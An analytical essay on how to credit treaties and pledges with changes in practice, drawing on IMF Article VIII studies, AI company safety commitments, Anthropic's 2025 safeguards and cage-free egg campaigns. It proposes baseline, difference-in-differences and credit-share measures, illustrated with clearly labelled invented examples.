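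They illustrated the mistake with a school board member who wants to know whether budget cuts have harmed the school orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where rehearsals have fallen by 75%, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. The orchestras make about the same small number of mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier music. Counting broken promises without considering how hard they were to keep has the same flaw.

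Downs and colleagues called the missing measure the depth of cooperation, meaning how far a treaty requires a government to depart from what it would have done without it. Since nobody can observe what would have happened without the treaty, they suggested comparing its requirements with conditions when governments signed it, or with the trend in earlier years. Many well-kept treaties look shallow by this standard. In the first agreement of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of land-based missile launchers. The Americans were not building any then, and the Soviets could finish the ones they had started. Most of the cuts in ozone-damaging gases that people credit to the Montreal Protocol came before governments ratified it.

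Deeper treaties are harder to sustain. In the paper's worked example, two countries start with tariffs of 100%, and each can punish cheating by abandoning the agreement. A threat to abandon it for two periods is enough to sustain a 5% cut in tariffs, but even a threat to abandon it forever cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of cooperating.

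The theory does not easily explain the treaties that removed intermediate-range missiles from Europe and cut long-range nuclear arsenals. These treaties required large reductions but had few provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues answered that the Soviet system was collapsing, so earlier Soviet behaviour was a poor guide to what the country would have done without the treaties. That is reasonable, but it lets them set aside some of the best evidence against their view.

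By this argument, a high rate of compliance with an AI pledge can be a bad sign. Suppose ten companies that already publish a safety report promise to publish one, and all ten do. Ten others that have never tested whether their models can help with biological weapons promise to start, and six do. The first pledge has the higher compliance rate, but only the second could have changed what companies did. The eight companies that signed the Seoul commitments and had published no safety framework by December 2025 broke their promise, but their failure also suggests that the commitments required more of some companies than they would have done anyway.

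### A promise to the International Monetary Fund

The best-known dispute over whether signing changes behaviour concerns Article VIII of the treaty that governs the International Monetary Fund (IMF). A government that accepts it promises not to restrict payments for current international transactions. For instance, if a local company owes money for imports, the government must let it obtain the foreign currency to pay. Acceptance is voluntary and permanent, and the IMF neither rewards governments directly for signing nor punishes those that don't.

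Beth Simmons argued in *International Law and State Behavior* (2000) that signing still makes a difference. A government that signs stakes its reputation with investors and traders, who can take their business elsewhere if it breaks its word. After controlling for economic conditions, Simmons estimated that signing made a government up to 27 percentage points less likely to restrict payments.

von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reanalysed the same data, which covered up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Signatories restricted payments in 26% of the years observed and non-signatories in 76%. But much of the change came before anyone signed. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% over roughly the last four years before signing. In those years they already behaved like signatories, once von Stein had allowed for economic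 conditions.

The IMF's procedure helps explain this pattern. Its staff usually pressed a government to lift its restrictions, and urged it to sign only once it had largely done so. Comparing signatories with non-signatories is therefore like judging a drug by comparing people who chose to take it with people who didn't, when the two groups may have differed in health beforehand.

Controlling for wealth or growth does not solve the problem if governments also differ in ways nobody has measured, such as their commitment to open markets. Von Stein therefore estimated three equations together: one for whether a country signs, one for whether a signatory restricts payments, and one for whether a non-signatory does. Each has an error term, which represents everything missing from the data. Here, u is the error term in the signing equation, and e is the error term in either restriction equation.

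- If Cov(u, e) = 0, the unmeasured reasons for signing have nothing to do with restrictions, and an ordinary comparison is fair in this respect.
- If Cov(u, e) < 0, governments that are unusually keen to sign are also unusually reluctant to restrict payments. An ordinary comparison then credits the treaty with the effect of that reluctance.

The estimated correlation was −0.53 for signatories, clearly different from zero, and −0.34 for non-signatories, which could have been chance. After accounting for selection, von Stein estimated that signing made a government 13 percentage points less likely to restrict payments in the first year after it lifted its restrictions, and made almost no difference after that. Von Stein concluded that Article VIII mainly screened countries, because those willing and able to meet the conditions for signing would have complied anyway.

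### How much of the effect survives?

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both describe practice and change it. A government that plans to comply is more likely to sign, and signing gives it more to lose if it stops complying when its economy weakens. They also suggested that the treaty may deserve credit for some of the improvement before signing, because a government that intends to sign has good reason to practise first.

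von Stein had considered this possibility and found it unconvincing. Countries were more likely to restrict payments in the years after signing than in the year they signed, which is odd behaviour for a government protecting a new reputation. Countries that eventually signed had also behaved better than those that never did, even when signing was still many years away. This favours screening as an explanation of the long-term difference, but it can't rule out some preparation in the last few years.

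In the statistical part of their reply, Simmons and Hopkins showed that most of the gap between the two estimates came from other modelling choices, especially how each study allowed for the time since a country's last restriction. When they changed only that feature of Simmons's original model, its estimate for a country one year past its last restriction fell to about 12 points, close to von Stein's 13. They also argued that one variable in von Stein's model predicted signing so perfectly that the results were unreliable.

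They then compared similar countries directly. They could observe 66 countries for the four years before signing, the year of signing and the year after, and they searched 1,634 other six-year periods for countries that had behaved similarly but not signed. They required an exact match on how often a country had restricted payments in the first four years, and also used signs of political will, such as openness to foreign capital and membership of the world trade system. Between 42 and 47 signatories had a good match, depending on how the researchers filled gaps in the data. In the year after signing, signatories were 24 percentage points less likely than their matches to restrict payments, though the 95% confidence interval ran from 4 to 43 points.

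Matching is easier to trust than a model with many unobserved variables, but it can account only for what researchers can measure. It also left out about a third of the signatories, for which there was no match. In one matched sample, the share of future signatories with restrictions fell only from 70.5% to 65.9% before signing, so the countries that changed most before signing may be among those left out.

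Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues (2018), in *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science*, revisited the dispute with a model that allows for unmeasured differences but makes fewer assumptions about their statistical form. They estimated that signing reduced the chance of restrictions by 5.9 points for the countries that signed and would have reduced it by 10.5 points for those that did not, which suggests that the countries with the most to change stayed out. The effect on signatories lasted about ten years, much longer than either side had found.

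The promise probably both selected countries and changed them, though it changed them less than Simmons first estimated. Estimates as good as these are unlikely for AI pledges, which have a few dozen signatories at most and a few years of history. The IMF case may also be unusually favourable to treaties. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) reviewed 224 studies and found that treaties had mostly failed to produce their intended effects, except those on trade and finance. Traders soon notice when a government blocks a payment, but an AI company's customers are unlikely to notice that it skipped a test.

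### What signatories were already doing in 2023

When seven companies made their commitments to the White House in July 2023, the law firm Slaughter and May reported some scepticism about how much would change. It pointed out that the companies would already be testing their models before release, and that several already published some information about them. The firm gave no evidence for the point about testing, but at least one signatory, Anthropic, had described its red-teaming in a 2022 publication, so the pledge cannot have caused the company to start red-teaming.

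The pledge might still have made tests more frequent or more thorough. A company that had one team attack one model in 2022 could have kept doing only that, or started testing every model against a longer list of dangers. The commitments named subjects for testing, including biological, chemical and nuclear threats, and Wang and colleagues found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had covered the full list by the end of 2024. It would be much more useful to know whether either company covered that list before July 2023 than whether it did any red-teaming at all.

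Companies that signed early had higher White House scores. The table combines the two groups' actual averages with two sets of invented baselines.

| | First seven signatories | Next eight signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Actual average, end of 2024 | 69% | 45% |
| Invented baseline A | 65% | 25% |
| Change under A | 4 points | 20 points |
| Invented baseline B | 30% | 40% |
| Change under B | 39 points | 5 points |

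The actual scores fit baselines A and B equally well. Under baseline A, the early signatories signed because the pledge suited them, and the later ones made most of the changes. Under baseline B, the early signatories changed a great deal and the later ones hardly changed. The scores also exclude companies that never signed, so they cannot show how much practice would have changed without a pledge.

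Judging by the scores, the kind of company may have mattered more than the date it signed. Six of the first seven signatories belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety body, by the time of scoring, and they averaged 74%. Inflection, the only early signatory outside the forum, scored 37%, below the average for companies that signed two months later. One company is weak evidence, and the forum may have helped its members meet the commitments. But the pattern fits Wang and colleagues' suggestion that the pledge was closer to the early signatories' existing business.

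### The safeguards Anthropic switched on in May 2025

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a stronger candidate for a text that changed practice. In September 2023 the company promised stronger protections for any future model that could substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. It first applied those protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. They included classifiers, separate models that screen conversations and block help with making weapons. The company also tightened security to stop criminals from stealing the model's weights.

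The order of events suggests that the policy changed practice. Anthropic made its promise about 20 months before acting on it, when none of its models required the protections, so it was not simply describing its current practice. The policy also seems to have affected work inside the company during those months. Anthropic attributed extra hiring to it, and Karnofsky described feeling pressure to conclude that safeguards were on track, which people seldom feel under a rule they expect their employer to ignore.

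The policy may also have affected when Anthropic applied the protections, since it did so before establishing that Claude Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need them. A company with no written threshold could more easily have released the model first and waited for clearer evidence.

Rivals' actions in the same months weaken the case that Anthropic's written policy changed its practice. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 with a monitor that blocked dangerous biological and chemical requests, a month before Anthropic acted. By the end of August, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all said that their best models might have dangerous biological abilities and had reported some kind of filter. Their policies set different thresholds from Anthropic's and required different protections. The four companies most likely installed similar filters within a few months because their models had become more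 capable. Anthropic would probably have built a filter in 2025 whatever it had written in 2023, although perhaps a weaker one.

The companies differed more on security. Anthropic said it could protect its model weights against organised criminals and corporate spies. Google DeepMind said it had reached the second of five security levels defined by RAND, a research institute, as its own framework recommended for such a model. OpenAI did not specify which attackers it could stop, and xAI claimed to be secure against determined thieves other than governments but gave no details. Two of the companies reported roughly what their own policies required. This could be because the policies drove the work, or because each company had written down only what it was prepared to pay for.

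Some direct evidence suggests that practice influenced the text. Shortly before Anthropic had to meet its security standard, it changed the standard to no longer require protection against many insiders, namely those who have or can request access to the systems that process the model weights. The company may have decided that the original wording was unrealistic. But if it could not have met that wording, it complied in May 2025 partly by lowering the requirement.

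Rivals are also an imperfect comparison because OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their frameworks after Anthropic's and may have copied the idea of tying protections to dangerous abilities. If they did, Anthropic's text helped cause some of their safeguards, and comparing Anthropic with them would understate the text's effect.

The policy probably led Anthropic to start its security work earlier and take it further, and may have led it to introduce the filters sooner. It deserves less credit for Anthropic having filters at all. This judgement rests on public statements, several of them by people with an interest in the policy's reputation, and internal records could easily change it. The company's later weakening of the policy does not affect what caused the safeguards in 2025.

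### How the date of a check changes the verdict

In September 2024, Anthropic had promised stronger protections, but none of its models had them. By June 2025, it had put that promise into practice. Anthropic hadn't broken its promise in the meantime, because it applied only to more dangerous models. But a text can also become practice after staff have ignored it for years.

András Tilcsik's *From Ritual to Reality* (2010) followed a government agency in a post-communist country over time. The agency adopted a policy that its staff at first treated as a ritual, with little effect on how they worked. As the staff changed, the policy became real practice. A researcher who had visited only in the early years would have reported a textbook case of decoupling, in which formal policy and daily work are separate, and one who had visited only at the end would have missed that stage.

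This case gives some support to the idea that a written policy can lead to later changes in practice, although one agency is not enough to tell how often that happens. It also makes credit harder to assign. The people who adopted the empty policy gave later staff something to use, but the policy did not change the work while the earlier staff remained. If the newcomers would have worked the same way without any policy, they deserve nearly all the credit.

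Changes of personnel can also weaken a commitment. In a later study of Article VIII, Warren and co-authors found that a government's shift to the left or right affected whether the country complied. Similarly, an AI company might test its models carefully under one head of safety and stop under the next, without changing the text of its framework.

Reviewers should date any judgment about whether a text changed practice, and a reviewer who can check only twice should space the checks far apart. Recording who was doing the work at each check also helps. If a company begins testing only after it replaces its research director, the new director is a plausible cause, but if testing begins under the same managers soon after they sign a pledge, the pledge is a more plausible cause.

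### Before and after, with and without

The best evidence would be dated records of the same practice before and after adoption, at companies that adopted the text and at companies that did not. Let S be the share of new models that signatories test for dangerous abilities, and N the share that non-signatories test. Then

Effect of signing = (S after − S before) − (N after − N before)

Suppose signatories tested 40% of their models before the pledge and 90% after it, while non-signatories went from 30% to 60%. Testing rose 50 percentage points among signatories and 30 among non-signatories, so the pledge's estimated effect is the difference, 20 points. A reviewer who looked only at signatories would credit the pledge with all 50 points, and one who compared the two groups only after the pledge would credit it with 30.

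The calculation assumes that testing would have grown equally in both groups without the pledge. This is more plausible if the companies have similar models and their testing had grown at similar rates for several years beforehand. Simmons and Hopkins took this approach when they matched countries on their earlier restrictions. Companies whose models are far behind make poor comparisons because they may have had nothing dangerous to test for.

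The baseline for measuring a pledge's effect should start well before signing day. A company negotiating a pledge in March may begin testing in April so that it can sign safely in July. If the reviewer sets the baseline in June, those tests will count as existing practice, even though the negotiations caused them. Starting in the previous year avoids this mistake, but the reviewer then has to find out whether the negotiations or something else led to the April tests. If non-signatories copy the signatories, comparing the two groups will understate the pledge's effect.

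Because there are so few leading AI developers, comparisons within a company may be more useful than comparisons between companies. Ee and O'Brien noticed that the White House commitments on identifying AI-generated content apparently covered audio and images but not text. If the signatories' work on marking audio and images sped up after July 2023 and their work on text did not, the pledge would be one possible reason. But text is also technically harder to mark, so the reviewer would need to know whether work on text was already falling further behind before the pledge.

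Internal documents could show whether the policy changed practice, which the numbers can't. For the May 2025 safeguards, the most useful would be Anthropic's security budgets and hiring plans from before September 2023, later funding requests that cite the policy, and the launch plans for Claude Opus 4. If the launch plans show that managers were ready to release the model but waited for protections the policy required, the policy changed practice. If the security team had planned the same work for the same date before anyone drafted the policy, then it described what the company already intended to do. Equivalent records from OpenAI and Google DeepMind would show how much of the same work those companies were doing under different rules.

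## What each rule would credit in the same case

Outsiders seldom get the internal records that could settle what a pledge changed, so a reviewer has to choose something else to count, such as signatures, tests, new tests or dangers found. In an invented example, that choice can change the answer eightfold.

### Ten invented developers

Suppose eight of ten AI developers sign a pledge to let outside experts test their models before release. The table shows what each developer did before the pledge and two years after it.

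| Developers | Signed | Outside testing before | Outside testing two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| D | Yes | No | Yes, and the testers find a dangerous flaw, which D fixes |
| E | Yes | No | Yes, but the tests are too weak to find anything |
| F, G and H | Yes | No | No |
| I | No | Yes, in secret | Yes, in secret |
| J | No | No | No |

The four rules give different counts, all accurate, because each measures something different. A minister who counts signatures would credit the pledge with eight developers. A reviewer who counts the signatories that test would credit it with five, A to E. A, B and C were already testing, so someone who counts only changes from the baseline would credit it with two, D and E. Someone who counts only results would credit it with D alone.

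Credit for a pledge is separate from credit for a developer. Developers A, B and C started testing before anyone asked them to, so they deserve the credit for it, not the pledge. The same is true of developer I. A reviewer who wants to know how many developers test their models, whatever the reason, should count six.

### The formula

The reasoning behind the count of changes can be written as a formula:

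Credit to the text = the sum, over all developers, of (practice after − practice before) × the share of that change due to the text

In symbols:

C = Σ (yᵢ − xᵢ) × sᵢ

Here yᵢ is 1 if developer i tests after the pledge and 0 if it doesn't, xᵢ is defined the same way for the period before the pledge, and sᵢ is the share of the change due to the pledge, from 0 to 1. Eight of the ten developers did not change, so they add 0 to the sum. If D and E both started only because of the pledge, the total is 1 + 1 = 2.

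If E would have started anyway because a large customer had asked for outside tests, E's share is 0 and the total falls to 1, although five signatories still test. The pledge keeps its credit for the flaw, since D found it. If instead D would have started anyway, the total is also 1, but the pledge has added only E's useless programme, so its credit for results falls to zero. A reviewer therefore needs to know which programmes the pledge caused as well as how many.

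The share will often be a fraction. If D would have started testing three years later without the pledge, the pledge caused three of D's five years of testing over a five-year period, and the share is 0.6. Practice can also be a fraction, such as the proportion of a developer's models that it tests. A reviewer could give more weight to developers with more dangerous models, because the simple version treats a small laboratory and a market leader alike.

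The formula fails when a pledge preserves a practice that would otherwise have ended. Suppose A's new head of research wants to cut outside testing to save money, and the testing team survives by pointing to the pledge. A tested before the pledge and still tests after it, so the change is zero and the formula gives the pledge no credit, whatever the share. Simmons and Hopkins thought the IMF treaty worked partly this way. The reviewer can fix this by replacing "practice before" with an estimate of what A would be doing now without the pledge, and should then leave out the share, because the estimate already allows for other causes.

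Shares can also add up to more than 1. If D started testing because of a pledge and a new law, and neither would have been enough alone, the minister and the legislator can each truthfully say that D would not be testing without them. A foundation that funded both campaigns and added up their claims would count D twice. It can split the credit in half, but this bookkeeping rule does not measure who did more.

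### When the public record is incomplete

So far the reviewer has known everything, but suppose public documents show testing at only four of the five signatories that do it. Follow-through then looks like 50% instead of 63%, which is a fairly small error. The effect on the count of changes depends on which developer is missing. The reviewer still finds two changes if it is A, but only one if it is D. In that case, the only new programme on record cannot find anything.

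Mistakes about dates can do more damage. Suppose A, B and C tested for years without publishing anything, and A and B began to publish only when the pledge drew attention to the subject. C still publishes nothing. The record shows no signatories testing before the pledge and four testing after it. A reviewer would credit the pledge with four changes, twice the true number, even though the record omits C.

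If Developer I reveals its tests after the pledge without saying when they began, it will look like a non-signatory that has just started testing. Because there are only two non-signatories, this one wrong date will make testing appear to have risen by 50 percentage points among them, compared with 25 points among the eight signatories. A reviewer who compares the two groups would conclude that signing the pledge reduced testing, the opposite of what the correct date would show.

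### Counting hens instead of pledges

Animal-welfare researchers have made this kind of calculation with real data. For years, charities have pressed food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens, and more than 2,700 companies have promised to do so, according to Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded many of the campaigns. In 2019 a researcher estimated what all such campaigns between 2005 and 2018 had achieved, along with similar ones for chickens raised for meat. Instead of counting pledges, the researcher started with the hens they covered and made a series of deductions. For the United States, the steps were as follows:

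- Companies with pledges used between 210 and 270 million hens.
- Between 18% and 26% of US eggs would have been cage-free without the campaigns, partly because of state laws. That left 160 to 210 million hens that would otherwise have been in cages.
- Companies would follow through for between 33% and 85% of the hens.

The researcher judged each range to have a 90% chance of containing the true figure. Taking the middle of each gives 240 million hens covered by pledges, 187 million that would otherwise have been caged, and about 110 million that would benefit, which is less than half the number from a simple count of hens covered.

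The researcher then estimated that the pledges would matter for 4 to 36 years before something else, such as a new law, made them irrelevant. After dividing by the cost of the campaigns, the researcher concluded that each dollar had affected between 9 and 120 years of chicken life. This wide range fairly reflects what anyone knew. For pledges about meat chickens, which were newer, the estimate of follow-through ranged from 1% to 94%.

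The calculation left out what charities would later spend on making companies keep their promises. One charity, Compassion in World Farming, estimated that winning a pledge accounts for half the total cost and following it up for the other half. If that is roughly right, the people who check on a company year after year may deserve as much credit as those who won the pledge.

Most of the pledges have now come due, so there is better evidence of what happened. That evidence supports at least four different measures of success.

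| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Pledges due by 2024 that companies had kept by July 2025, worldwide | 92% |
| All pledges that companies had carried out by mid-2025, worldwide | About 52% |
| US cage-free hens in July 2026, compared with the hens covered by US pledges | About 66% |
| Extra US cage-free hens, compared with the hens that pledges should have freed from cages | About 43% |

The first figure comes from *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%* (Sarfas, 2025). It leaves out pledges due in 2025, which numbered more than 1,000 according to Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice*. It counts each company once, however many eggs it buys, and counts a pledge as kept only if the company announces that it has kept it. A company could therefore keep its pledge and still count as a failure. For example, campaigners suspected that the grocery chain Trader Joe's was switching to cage-free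 eggs, although it had published no figures.

Open Philanthropy counted more than 1,400 companies that had carried out their pledges. The second figure is that count divided by the number of companies that had made a pledge. Some of those that had not yet carried out theirs still had time to do so.

For the third, the US Department of Agriculture (USDA 2026) estimated that the country had about 149 million cage-free hens on 1 July. In 2018 it estimated that US pledges covered about 225 million hens. Dividing the first number by the second does not give a rate of follow-through, because some of the 149 million hens lay eggs for companies that never made a pledge.

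The fourth figure comes closest to the formula. *Egg Industry Statistics* puts the cage-free share of US hens at about 48% in May 2026, which implies a flock of about 310 million. On the 2019 estimate's assumptions, about 22% of these hens, or 68 million, would have been cage-free without the campaigns. That leaves 81 million extra cage-free hens, or 43% of the 187 million that would otherwise have been caged. This is in the lower part of the range predicted in 2019.

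Even 43% may give the pledges too much credit. The 2019 estimate allowed for laws in four states, but Vox's *The real reason all of your eggs still aren’t cage-free* (2026) reports that a dozen have now passed them. Open Philanthropy notes that the grocery chain Kroger sells only cage-free eggs in the seven states that require it, but falls short of its pledge elsewhere. The laws probably deserve most of the credit in those seven states. Open Philanthropy also concedes that laws may be the main reason for the slowest companies' progress, which accounts for more than 30 million hens.

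But legislators may have found it easier to ban cages once large buyers had promised to give them up. Vox describes the corporate and legislative campaigns as interlocking, and its reporter worked on one of the state laws. If each campaign needed the other, no calculation can neatly divide credit for the hens between them.

The baseline is uncertain too. One count puts the cage-free share of US hens at 5.7% at the start of 2016, while Open Philanthropy gives about 13% for roughly the same time. In a flock of 300 million, the difference is more than 20 million hens.

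A worldwide pledge can also succeed in one place and fail in another. According to LiveNews.co.nz's *Asia Left Behind* (2026), a press release from campaigners, Unilever reports that all its eggs in Europe and North America are cage-free, but its latest figure for Asia and Oceania is 7%. The hotel company IHG reports that 99.2% of its US hotels met its commitment in 2025, compared with none in Greater China. *Company Perspectives On Cage-Free Egg Commitments In China* (Mukha, 2026) reports that most businesses that promised cage-free eggs there by 2025 have not kept that promise. Crediting such pledges as "global" would hide the places where they had the least effect. An AI developer could likewise test its best-known model and neglect the others.

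All these figures measure practice, since they count hens kept outside cages, but they don't measure how well the hens live. Vox calls leaving the cage a major improvement, though it notes that investigators have found cruel conditions on cage-free farms too.

The same method would be much harder to apply to AI safeguards, because the US government counts hens every month and nobody does the same for safety tests. A reviewer of an AI pledge could still state each deduction separately, which is the most useful feature of the 2019 estimate. Anyone who expects 80% follow-through instead of 59% could then change that number and recalculate the total.

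### What each rule encourages

Companies and campaigners will respond to whatever reviewers count. If reviewers count signatures, F gets the same credit as D without paying for any tests. Developers then have reason to sign anything too vague to constrain them, and campaigners have reason to approach the companies most willing to sign, whether or not those companies build dangerous models.

Counting follow-through encourages companies to promise little, because small promises are easier to keep. Companies can also raise the average by withdrawing. If F, G and H leave the pledge, follow-through among signatories rises from 63% to 100% without any more testing.

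Food companies have already withdrawn pledges in this way. *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust* (Ohlemeier, 2026) reports that the Humane League, a campaign group, found that Land O'Lakes and Flowers Foods had removed their cage-free policies and stopped reporting. A reviewer should keep dividing by the original number of signatories so that such withdrawals don't raise the score.

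Ahold Delhaize, which owns several US grocery chains, moved its cage-free deadline from 2025 to 2032. A reviewer who uses only the new deadline would record nothing overdue. After a year of protests, the company agreed in March 2026 to set targets every two years and publish its progress annually, Vox reports. If it meets those targets, the campaigners who organised the protests will deserve a good part of the credit, because the original promise had not been enough.

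Counting change from the baseline has the opposite problem, because it rewards companies that looked bad at the start. A developer that expects a pledge next year could postpone its tests until after signing. It could also hide the tests it already runs, announce them as new after signing, and credit the pledge with a change that never happened. Reviewers can reduce the temptation by giving developers separate credit for what they did before the pledge, provided that dated records support it.

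If only results count, developers will prefer results that are easy to produce. Testers may find hundreds of rude answers from a chatbot but no cases where it helps with biological weapons. A developer could report newly found rude answers every month and neglect the more serious danger. A careless developer would also have more flaws to find than a careful one, and could earn more credit for finding them. Campaigners are similarly tempted to ask for whatever they can measure. Removing cages was a good demand partly because outsiders can check it easily, but few AI safeguards are so visible.

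The change in a developer's practice multiplied by the share of that change due to the pledge's text is the best measure of what the pledge achieved. But it is also the hardest to estimate, and it gives developers a reason to hide their earlier work. Reporting the other counts beside it makes manipulation harder. For example, if a developer passes off its old tests as new, the count of changes goes up, but a reviewer who also looks at results may notice that the supposedly new programme is mature and already has years of findings. The table compares the four rules in four real cases.

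| Case | By text | By practice | By change due to the text | By result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's hiring law | Full credit to the sponsors | 44 audit reports found by November 2024 | Most of the 44, plus employers that dropped the software | No evidence yet of fairer hiring |
| Seoul pledge to publish safety frameworks | 20 signatories | 12 published frameworks | Fewer than 12, since Anthropic already had one | Unknown |
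| Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause | Full credit in 2023, for a promise largely withdrawn by 2026 | No known pause | No known pause, though the promise may have sped up other safety work | Unknown |
| Anthropic's safeguards of May 2025 | Full credit to the 2023 policy | Filters and tighter security in use | Probably earlier and stronger security, but little credit for having filters at all | Unknown |
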